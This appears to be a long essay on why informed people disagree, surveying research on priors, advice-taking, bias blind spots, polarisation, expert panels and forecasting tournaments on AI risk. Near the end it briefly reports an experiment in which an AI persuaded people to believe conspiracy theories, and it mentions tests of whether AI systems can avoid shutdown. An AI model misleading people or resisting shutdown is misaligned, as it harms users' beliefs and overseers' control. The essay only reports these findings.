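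To make this precise, Hanson imagines a stage before a person knows which prior she will get. Her beliefs at that stage are her pre-prior. He proposes that her actual prior should match what she would believe if she started from her pre-prior and learned which priors everyone had received.

Suppose two astronomers, Vera and Edwin, have the same data, but her prior gives a 70% chance that the universe is finite and his gives 30%. If Vera thinks they could just as easily have received each other's priors, whatever the size of the universe, then learning who got which prior would give her no evidence about its size. She should therefore assign the same probability to a finite universe whether she got her own prior or Edwin's. But Hanson's rule requires her to assign 70% in the first case and 30% in the second.

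Vera can keep her prior only by believing something odd about its origin. If she and Edwin were, overall, as likely to get each other's priors as their own, she must think she had a 70% chance of getting the prior that favours a finite universe if the universe is finite, but only a 30% chance if it is infinite. She must also think Edwin's prior tends to favour the wrong answer. Hanson's *Rationality Requires Common Priors* (2018) describes this as believing that "my prior had special origins". Genes don't assign priors this way, and Hanson thinks culture doesn't either.

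The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where most students accepted a distinction between truths that depend only on the meanings of words and truths that depend on the world. Most students at Harvard rejected it. Cohen thought he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, and this disturbed him because he had no reason to think Oxford had given him better judgement.

Hanson's argument depends on his rule, and people can reasonably doubt that a stage nobody ever went through should constrain what they believe now. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a response to the paper, calls the argument "not clearly right" but important if it is right.

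That verdict seems fair. The argument makes it awkward to hold on to a belief one has only because of luck, but it doesn't prove that holding on to it is irrational.

### How much do people favour their own opinions?

Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field. People evidently overrate themselves, but these surveys don't show how people respond when someone contradicts them.

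Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, tested this by asking 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw another student's answer to each question and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. Yaniv measured how far they moved:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The Suez Canal opened in 1869. Suppose a student thinks it opened in 1905, hears that someone else said 1830, and settles on 1885. She has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the other answer, giving it a weight of about 0.27, which was the average in the experiment. Splitting the difference would have given 1867 or 1868, much closer to the correct date. The advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, so a weight of around 0.5 would have made sense, but 28 of the 30 students averaged less.

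Students who knew more history gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for those who knew less. In a second experiment, with 48 students, the more knowledgeable ones gave a weight of 0.33 to answers close to their own but only 0.17 to distant ones.

Later estimates are higher. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which people gave advice an average weight of 0.39, rising to 0.48 when they had reason to think the advice was good. The paper's own study looked at 49 contestants on a Norwegian game show, who could win up to about $10,000 by guessing things like how far a cow walks in a day. They gave advice a weight of 0.58, so they clearly didn't assume that they knew best. Even that weight may have been too low, because they chose when to ask for advice and it always came from more than one person.

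Even the lower figures are too high to explain a dispute like Dana and Tom's. After the first regional trial, she was at 57% and he was at 18%. If each moved 27% of the way towards the other, they would be at about 46% and 29%, and the gap would shrink from 39 points to 18. Either people favour their own opinions much more in real arguments than when guessing dates, or something else sustains Dana and Tom's disagreement.

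### Everyone else is biased

People also think that they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The bias blind spot*, described several biases to people, who rated themselves as less prone to them than their peers. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read about the tendency to do so. Only about a quarter then accepted that they had probably been too generous to themselves. In later replications, mostly with Americans, people rated themselves as less biased than others by an average of about one standard deviation.

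In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire covering 14 biases. According to Carnegie Mellon University, only one of 661 adults claimed to be more biased than average. People with larger blind spots were more likely to ignore advice, as Cowen and Hanson would expect. The size of the blind spot had little to do with intelligence or decision-making skill, so feeling unbiased is poor evidence of being unbiased.

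### Would ordinary overconfidence do?

These studies support the claim that people favour their own judgement, but self-deception also requires a motive. Yaniv thinks his students stuck to their answers simply because they could remember why they had said 1905 but had no idea why someone else had said 1830. This would explain why students who knew more changed their answers less. The students also answered privately on a computer, so they had no need to save face.

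A 2018 study by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues counts against this explanation. They secretly swapped some answers, so that people saw their own answer labelled as advice and the adviser's answer labelled as their own. People favoured whichever answer they thought was theirs, even when the reasons they had were for the one labelled as advice. The researchers suggest that this is a form of caution, because other people's interests often differ from our own, though it looks a lot like a self-favouring prior. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* similarly argues that people who ignore harmless advice in the laboratory also live in a world where trusting others too easily can be disastrous. Someone can have this habit without wanting any particular answer to be true.

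The bias blind spot may also arise without self-deception. Pronin (2007) accepts that people like to think well of themselves, but points to two other causes. People look inward for signs of bias and find none, because bias mostly works unconsciously. They also assume that they see the world as it is, and that anyone who sees it differently must therefore be biased. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots were more likely to rate themselves above average at easy tasks and below average at difficult ones. A desire to flatter themselves would not, alone, explain the below-average ratings.

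Cowen and Hanson's main evidence of a motive is that academics who accept the theory of disagreement still disagree, even with each other. Several of these academics told them that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or destroy their identity. They seem to want more from their opinions than truth, but if they can say so openly, they aren't hiding that motive from themselves.

Others may think the theory doesn't apply to them because their opponents are unreasonable. Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2015) gives the example of Winston Smith in George Orwell's *1984*, who decides he must be mad because his torturer, O'Brien, is much cleverer than he is and has already considered everything Winston could say. Caplan points out that Aumann's theorem gives Winston no reason to defer unless O'Brien is also reasoning honestly.

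Cowen and Hanson reply that hardly anyone can be sure of being the reasonable one. They call people "meta-rational" if they seek only the truth and don't favour themselves, and they argue that such people must be extremely rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 of two billion people is meta-rational, and each person has 100 long conversations with others chosen at random. The number of conversations between two meta-rational people would be:

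(1/10,000)² × 100 × 2,000,000,000 / 2 = 1,000

Pairs of meta-rational people should stop disagreeing, but Cowen and Hanson know of no pairs that have, apart from a few cases such as cults. This is weaker evidence against such pairs than it seems, because if a thousand existed, they would include at most 2,000 people, or one in a million. Someone with 1,000 acquaintances would then have only about a 0.1% chance of knowing one of them. Still, the argument makes it unlikely that meta-rational people are common.

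The claim about people's own standards is also doubtful. Cowen and Hanson give examples of conduct that people condemn, such as a school administrator who favours his son for an award and a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest. People may object to these conflicts of interest without objecting when someone trusts her own judgement. Cowen and Hanson themselves note that people often look down on those who agree too easily and lack "the courage of their convictions". If Dana admires independent judgement in Tom as much as in herself, she isn't violating her own standards.

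So lasting disagreement is good evidence that people trust themselves more than they can justify, but it is weak evidence of self-deception.

### May rational people start from different priors?

One of Caplan's readers suggested the simpler conclusion that most people who disagree just have different priors. Whether this would make them irrational depends on whether a body of evidence supports only one degree of belief in any claim, as philosophers who defend uniqueness hold, or can leave room for several, as permissivists hold.

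Roger White defended uniqueness in 2005 by imagining a pill that makes you believe one side of a question at random. If the evidence permitted either belief, he argued, weighing it carefully would be no more likely to lead to the truth than taking the pill. Permissivists reply that people can reasonably have different standards. William James, for example, distinguished between wanting to believe truths and wanting to avoid errors. A person who cares more about avoiding errors may reasonably need more evidence before believing something.

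Morris (1995) asked why economists let people have different preferences but usually assume that everyone has the same prior. One answer is that a belief, unlike a preference for tea over coffee, has to match the world. This is a good reason to question differences between priors, but it doesn't show that only one prior is reasonable.

Permissivism can therefore excuse some disagreements, but it gives little support to self-favouring priors. Dana might reasonably demand more evidence than Tom does before changing how a firm pays people. That wouldn't entitle her to assume, without evidence, that his judgment on the matter is worse than hers.

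### Should equals meet halfway?

Philosophers also debate how you should respond when you disagree with an epistemic peer, someone who is as well informed as you are and reasons just as well. In 2007 David Christensen gave the example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. You work out that each person owes $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks you should become much less confident in your answer and consider your friend's about equally likely. You can't use your own calculation to dismiss your friend's answer, since that calculation is what you disagree about.

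Adam Elga defended a similar view that year and pointed out a strange consequence of rejecting it. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging which horse won a close race, but whenever you disagree, you give yourself a 70% chance of being right. After ten disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about seven. You could then conclude that you are the better judge without learning which horses won.

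Thomas Kelly objected that meeting halfway can ignore the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports only 30% confidence in a claim, but Dana misreads it and is 70% confident, and Tom misreads it even more badly and is 90% confident. If they split the difference, both will be 80% confident. Kelly finds it hard to believe that this makes 80% reasonable. In his view, people who disagree should consider both the evidence and each other's opinions, so someone who read the evidence correctly may not have to move as far as someone who misread it.

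Kelly is right that agreement can't turn bad reasoning into good reasoning. But his view is hard to apply, because the person who misread the evidence usually thinks she read it correctly. Elga and Christensen's advice is more useful when two people really have equally good records.

But few real opponents consider each other peers. Elga pointed out that people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related questions, so each has reasons to think the other's judgement is poor. This lets most political disagreements continue. People can also easily use this reasoning to favour themselves. Dana, for example, could dismiss anyone who disagrees with her often enough.

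Even people who fully trust each other shouldn't always average their estimates. Suppose two doctors start at even odds that a patient has an infection. They then see results from independent tests, and one raises her estimate to 80% while the other raises his to 60%. Those estimates are odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so combining the evidence gives odds of 6 to 1, or about 86%, which is higher than either doctor's estimate.

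### Would disagreeing less make people more accurate?

Cowen and Hanson advise people to ask how sure they can be that they are more honest with themselves than their opponents are. They suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as having a personal stake, getting emotional or being unwilling to consider opposing arguments. People might then disagree only with those who show these signs more strongly than they do. Cowen and Hanson don't recommend agreeing with everyone, which is impossible, and they note that a middle position can be defined in many ways.

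They admit that people could easily choose whichever signs make their opponents look worse. The bias blind spot makes this likely. Scopelliti and colleagues also found that people with larger blind spots benefited less from training meant to reduce a different bias, so they may be the least able to use this advice even though they need it most.

Listening to others does usually help, even if people do it badly. Suppose two people's errors are independent and equally large on average. If one of them gives the other's estimate a weight of w, her typical error shrinks to √((1 − w)² + w²) of its original size:

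Equal weight: √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71

Yaniv's average: √(0.73² + 0.27²) ≈ 0.78

She would therefore reduce her error by 29% if she gave advice equal weight, and by 22% if she gave it as much weight as Yaniv's students did. The students' average error actually fell by about 20%, from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that giving advice more weight would have reduced the remaining error by only 3% to 6%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

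Favouring your own opinion reduces your accuracy more when many people disagree with you. If you and eight advisers are equally accurate and your errors are independent, weighting all nine opinions equally would reduce your typical error by 67%. But Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that people give a group of advisers about the same total weight whether it has two members or eight. If that weight is 0.27, the error falls by only 26%. In their own experiments, people estimated the calories in various foods from other people's guesses, and were more accurate when they couldn't form their own opinion first.

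These gains depend on people making different mistakes. On the Norwegian game show, averaging the contestants' guesses with the advice they received would have improved accuracy very little. Løhre and Halkjelsvik explain that averaging helps most when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Dana would learn little about commission by consulting her sales team, whose pay gives them the same bias she has. She would probably learn more from Tom, even if he is biased too.

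## What else could keep well-informed people apart?

People who want only the truth and have no special faith in their own judgement can still disagree for years. They may make different assumptions about what evidence means, look for flaws in different places, trust different people, or have expectations so strong that nothing they see corrects them. If these causes account for most disagreement, hidden motives can explain only a small part of it.

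### Evidence that pushes people apart

Two honest people can see the same evidence and change their beliefs in opposite directions. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is better. This can happen only if something besides the disputed claim affects the evidence, and the two people disagree about that too.

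They suggest that this may explain why both sides in the 1979 death-penalty experiment became more confident after reading mixed evidence. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks there is a 20% chance that most experts agree. Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that it deters murder, but an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. So both expect to be in the minority. Alice and Bob both assume that 90% of studies get the right answer if the experts are right, but that if the experts are wrong, their bias makes a study no better than a coin toss.

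Now they read one study for deterrence and one against. If the experts are right, the chance of that pair of results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the experts are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Mixed results therefore suggest that the experts are wrong, which Alice and Bob both take as support for their own view. For Alice, the chance of the results is:

If the death penalty deters: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.218

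If it does not: 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.122

Her new confidence is:

(0.8 × 0.218) / (0.8 × 0.218 + 0.2 × 0.122) ≈ 0.88

Bob's numbers are the mirror image, so he falls from 20% to 12%. If new studies keep splitting evenly, Alice will approach 94% and Bob 6%, and they will stay there. But they could settle the matter by finding out what most experts think. If it turned out that the experts doubted deterrence, a long run of evenly split studies would persuade both Alice and Bob that it works. In real disagreements, background assumptions, such as whether a whole field of research is honest, are often much harder to check.

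To see whether people reason this way, Jern and colleagues showed 417 people a chart of how common four invented diseases were, followed by two conflicting test results for a patient. In one version, one test pointed to a common disease and the other to a rare one, so people should have dismissed the second test and become more certain of their first diagnosis. When the researchers pointed out that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% did become more certain, compared with 22% in a comparison group whose results favoured neither side. Without that reminder, the most common response was to become less certain. So some people polarise when they should, even when they don't care about the answer, but many don't. Later experiments with real political evidence have usually found that both sides move towards the evidence, so this mechanism may explain fewer disagreements than it could in theory.

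### Looking for flaws

A student choosing between two colleges can often predict that one would make her more left-wing and the other more right-wing. A standard Bayesian could never predict this about herself, because if she expected the evidence to raise her confidence in something, she would raise it now. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that most rational explanations of polarisation overlook this problem. Different background assumptions or sources can't solve it as long as people update in the standard way.

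Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, offers a solution based on searches that are easier to interpret when they succeed than when they fail. Suppose a coin toss decides which puzzle you see. If it lands heads, you see letters that some word completes, such as P?A?ET, and if it lands tails, no word fits. You find the word half the time when there is one. If you find "planet", you know that the coin landed heads. If you find nothing, the standard answer is that your confidence in heads should fall to a third, so that on average it stays where it started:

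0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5

But you may have a vague feeling that a word is there, and not know how far to trust it. Dorst thinks you can then reasonably lower your confidence by less. If it falls only to 45%, the average is:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 ≈ 0.59

Someone for whom a word means tails will drift the other way. Searching makes both people more accurate, lowering their average squared error from 0.25 to about 0.18, but their beliefs predictably diverge. Dorst reports an experiment in which searches like this did polarise people.

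Looking for flaws in an argument works similarly. Dana knows sales, so she can quickly see how a review of cancellations might have gone wrong. Tom can do the same with a sales report. If each spends an hour looking where flaws are easiest to find, each will learn something true, and they will probably disagree more afterward. As Dorst told MIT News, people "selectively look for flaws in different places".

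*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard rule. In the puzzle, lowering confidence to a third instead of 45% would slightly reduce the average squared error, to 0.17, so someone who knows that her confidence drifts upwards should correct for it. Dorst can answer that people rarely know how good they are at a particular search. It isn't clear who is right about rationality, but either way the mechanism works without a hidden motive.

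### Distrust that feeds itself

Imagine doctors choosing between an old treatment that helps half of patients and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each doctor uses the one she thinks works better and honestly reports her results to everyone. *Scientific Polarization* (2017), by the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall, adds to a model of this kind the rule that people give less weight to evidence from those whose opinions are further from their own.

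A doctor who has bad luck with the new treatment may go back to the old one. She then learns about the new treatment only from colleagues who still use it, whose results she has started to discount. If she discounts them heavily enough, she will never find out that she was wrong. The profession can split permanently even though nobody lies, every result is unbiased and everyone wants patients to recover.

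*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to several questions at once. If people judge each other's reliability by how much they agree overall, their opinions on unrelated questions start to cluster. This could explain why someone's opinion of gun control predicts her opinion of climate change. Many people take that correlation as evidence that people use both opinions to show loyalty to a group.

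Some distrust of this kind is reasonable, like Maria's doubts about the report on job training, but people in these models never check each other's track records. In the feedback experiments described earlier, partisans could check, and their bias shrank. Distrust based on disagreement is therefore most likely to last where nobody finds out who was right, as with many political questions.

### Trapped priors

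On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares political zealots to people with a phobia of dogs. Locking such a person in a room with a friendly Rottweiler doesn't cure her, because she is so frightened that a playful jump looks like an attack. She leaves with another terrible memory of a dog. Alexander calls her belief a trapped prior, because it determines how she experiences the evidence that should correct it. As a political example, he describes people who saw advice to wear a mask during the pandemic as a step towards dictatorship.

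A strong prior alone wouldn't trap anyone. Suppose she expects the dog to be a 9 out of 10 for danger, its behaviour deserves a 2, and her experience is 80% expectation:

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6

That is still better than she expected, so her fear should fade over many visits. It lasts only if something makes the visit as bad as she feared, such as her own panic, or if she counts her prior twice. For example, a Republican can reasonably doubt a Democrat's argument because Democrats have often been wrong before. But if she then counts it as another bad Democratic argument, she is using her opinion of Democrats as evidence for itself. She can make this mistake without wanting Democrats to be wrong, and Alexander thinks strong emotions make it more likely.

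Alexander admits that trapped priors don't explain self-serving bias, such as rich people's tendency to believe that low taxes on the rich help everyone. Dana's belief in commission is another example of this bias.

### Opposed groups move in parallel

Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, collects experiments in which good evidence moved committed people towards the view it supported. If many political beliefs were trapped, such evidence would have little effect on these people or would make them more extreme. In one experiment, about 1,000 Americans recruited online and a separate group of policy professionals either read or didn't read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Republicans initially liked the tax more than Democrats did, but the article moved both parties towards it by similar amounts, between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale.

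Coppock finds this pattern across many topics. A single article or advertisement typically moves people by about five percentage points, and a third to a half of the effect remains ten days later. None of the experiments showed one group moving towards the evidence while another moved away. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025) describes a study in which about 30% of ordinary people's attempts to persuade someone succeeded. Apparent backlash was rare enough to be measurement error.

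People may confuse being persuaded with being pleased, and so think that arguments fail. Coppock imagines an uncle who rants about border security at Thanksgiving. His niece may like him far less afterwards but be slightly more in favour of spending on the border.

### Changing conspiracy believers' minds

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since many researchers think people hold them for emotional or social reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons, while a control group chatted with it about something else. The arguments reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

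In June 2026 the journal *Science* published a warning about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had found stray rows in the public data and inconsistencies in how they screened participants. That September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which cover 2,044 believers and still show a drop of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

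In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes one at a time to find out why the conversations work. In the first of two new experiments, belief fell by about 11 points on a 100-point scale. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did calling the conversation a debate or halving the length of the AI's answers. But when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. A single tailored message worked almost as well as a conversation.

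Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that the reduction in belief didn't depend on whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person, so they don't seem to be simply deferring to a machine.

The follow-ups also tested beliefs that should be hard to give up if people hold them for social reasons. *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. The most convinced changed their minds most, though their belief also had the most room to drop. ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that tailored conversations weakened belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, people whose friends and family mostly shared their theory still lowered their belief by about 7 points more than the control group did. That is less than the 13-point effect across all participants,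 but the overall trend was too weak to rule out chance.

Arguments that sound good can also mislead people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. It could raise belief as well as lower it, although instructing it to be accurate greatly reduced its ability to raise belief. So people respond to what sounds like evidence, which can keep two sides of a dispute apart if they hear different things.

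These experiments are strong evidence that even committed believers respond to reasons. But most of the believers didn't change sides. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, only 23% of those who had leaned towards their theory leaned against it afterwards.

### What the hidden-motive side can reply

In all these experiments, researchers gave people the evidence. Outside the laboratory, people mostly choose what to read, and they may choose for the wrong reasons. Dana may search the cancellation reviews for flaws because she knows where to look, or because she wants to find some. Either way, she reads the same pages and finds the same flaws. The earlier experiment with videos of a man called Mark suggests that having a side to argue can direct such a search.

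Trust can be motivated too. *Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics* (Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou, 2026) models people who reject the other group's opinions because they dislike the group, without judging whether its members are reliable. Under some conditions, the disagreement never ends. To an observer, this could look much like the honest distrust that O'Connor and Weatherall describe. In Kim's experiments, hostility made people less receptive to unwelcome information.

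When people who disagree change their views by the same amount in the same direction, they remain as far apart as before. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues' *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), the political scientist Diana Mutz asks how people who always do this could ever reach a consensus. Andrew Little suggests that motivated reasoning may be why they don't. He thinks it usually weakens the effect of unwelcome evidence instead of reversing it, so a lack of backlash doesn't rule out such motives. James Druckman adds that Coppock didn't vary people's motives or study how they search for information.

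Little's argument may be right, but lasting disagreement is only weak evidence for motives. Honest people can change their opinions in the same direction and still be far apart at first, as with Dana and Tom's regional trials. They converge only if the evidence keeps supporting the same side and they remember it. In real life, evidence often supports both sides, and much of its effect fades within ten days. Opinions about a flat tax also depend on values, and facts alone may never bring people's values together.

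A better argument for hidden motives is that people's mistakes so often suit their interests. There is no reason to expect background assumptions, searches, distrust or strong priors to favour the person who has them. Dana has spent ten years among other salespeople and could have picked up her belief honestly from them. But the students who played plaintiff and defendant in the lawsuit experiments had no such history, and their estimates still favoured their own side.

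## What happens when experts try to settle a disagreement?

If Dana and Tom disagree only because they know different things, they should nearly agree once they have shared what they know. If Dana's pay is biasing her judgement, sharing information won't be enough. Their disagreement should then depend on what each of them has at stake, and it should shrink when they are paid more for accuracy than for loyalty. Or they may have started from very different assumptions about how firms work, in which case neither shared information nor money would narrow the disagreement much until events proved one of them wrong.

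Experts are good subjects for testing these predictions because they already know most of the arguments and have time to study the rest. Many political survey respondents, even paid ones, have barely thought about the questions before.

### One dataset, 73 teams

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same data and asked each team to test the well-known claim that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The data came from surveys in 31 countries between 1985 and 2016. Most of the researchers had taught data analysis. The organisers promised everyone co-authorship whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

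The teams produced 1,253 estimates. Just over half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter showed that immigration reduced support, and 17% showed that it increased support. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the claim in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

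The researchers disagreed even though they had the same data, and seeing each other's answers didn't change that. After the organisers revealed all the results, any team could change its preferred model and resubmit. None chose to, although a few had to correct coding mistakes. The teams had little to gain by changing, since they would be co-authors either way.

Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common decisions, such as which survey questions a team used. These explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' expertise, attitudes and prior beliefs explained at most another 1.2%, and about 95% remained unexplained. Many small choices seem to have combined to produce the variation, which nobody could trace to any one of them.

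In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams were testing several different hypotheses. The surveys covered six areas of policy, and immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions. In their *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answered that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's point still matters for disagreement in general. Dana and Tom might argue for two years about what is "best for the firm" when she means revenue and he means profit.

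### Do researchers find what they want to find?

Before the teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the answers to classify 31 teams as pro-immigration, 9 as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% showed a significant negative effect of immigration on support for social policies, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'.

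After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, skills and experience, Borjas and Breznau found that the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.085 on a standardised scale. Because most of the estimates were close to zero, this small difference was enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd.

Breznau co-wrote both papers, and the earlier one found no such link. Borjas and Breznau explain that the original analysis held the teams' modelling choices fixed, although ideology could affect the results through those choices. Similarly, if Dana's pay biases her only by affecting which reviews she reads, comparing her with someone who has read the same reviews would hide the bias. Five modelling choices, such as whether to use data from every country, accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between pro- and anti-immigration teams.

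This argument is right in principle, but without any adjustments, the average estimates were 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a difference of only 0.033. The larger difference appears when the analysis controls for academic discipline. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) traced it to the way Borjas and Breznau had coded their variables, which effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. A team that is the only one in its category can't affect the estimate for ideology, because the control for that category accounts for whatever is unusual about the team's results. These four teams' results went against the ideology hypothesis, and once Auspurg and Brüderl included them, the effect was no longer significant.

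Each side ran many models to support its case. Borjas and Breznau tried 883 and found an effect in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold for significance. Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 and found an effect in only three, all of them Borjas and Breznau's preferred model or close variants of it. The two sides disagree about which models are reasonable, and running more models can't settle that. In an earlier dispute, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) had likewise argued in *Reply to Auspurg* that researchers often can't agree on which models count as "justified".

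In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau replied that the claim of a coding error was false and that they saw no reason to correct their conclusions. But whether or not the coding was wrong, a result is weak if it depends on how one classifies 4 of 71 teams. Borjas and Breznau had themselves called their evidence exploratory and warned that they had very few anti-immigration teams, only nine.

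It isn't even obvious which result a biased researcher would have wanted. A commenter on the Stats and Society post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare. So the study is poor evidence for or against ideological bias among researchers.

Researchers can also favour the result they expect even when they don't care what the answer is. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) ran an experiment on people applying for research jobs at an international organisation. A simple programming mistake gave some applicants an unexpected result and others an expected one. Applicants were 20% more likely to find the mistake when the result was unexpected, though all of them had good reason to catch it because they wanted the job. If two honest researchers expect opposite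 results, each will tend to leave in the errors that the other would have caught.

### Four months of argument about extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity. It brought together superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events over short periods, and specialists in subjects such as nuclear war and AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that, with team discussion and cash prizes for accuracy, the specialists' knowledge and the forecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same good predictions.

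*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that specialists and superforecasters hardly changed each other's minds. The median specialist predicted a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster predicted 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed particularly about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that lasting disagreement would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians carefully weighing the evidence, but is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody is likely to prove them wrong soon. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated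 how worried others were.

This evidence fits their explanation, but it also fits honest disagreement. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it far surpasses humans should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The tournament also doesn't show what happens when forecasters are rewarded for accuracy, because nobody could check the forecasts for 2100 in time to award a prize.

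The short-range forecasts did face a test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they had given to the scores that AI models went on to achieve on three tests:

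| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

To compare the groups, divide each specialist figure by the superforecaster one. If the three results were independent, they would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 ≈ 18 to 1

The three scores weren't independent, since the same burst of progress raised them all, so the true figure is much lower. The figure also concerns only how fast AI improves. A superforecaster could admit being wrong about that and still think extinction is very unlikely.

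### Eight weeks on AI risk

The institute then tried again with a smaller group and a single subject. For *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. All the worried participants were specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read background material and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

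They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

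Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Differing expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The researchers asked participants to look for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system had certain dangerous abilities, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

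The groups' forecasts were closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a huge fall in population or widespread misery. The median forecast was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would far surpass humans and whether it would kill everyone or do some lesser harm.

The two groups also started with different views of the world. The sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly. The worried group thought about what had happened to other large mammals once humans arrived, and trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

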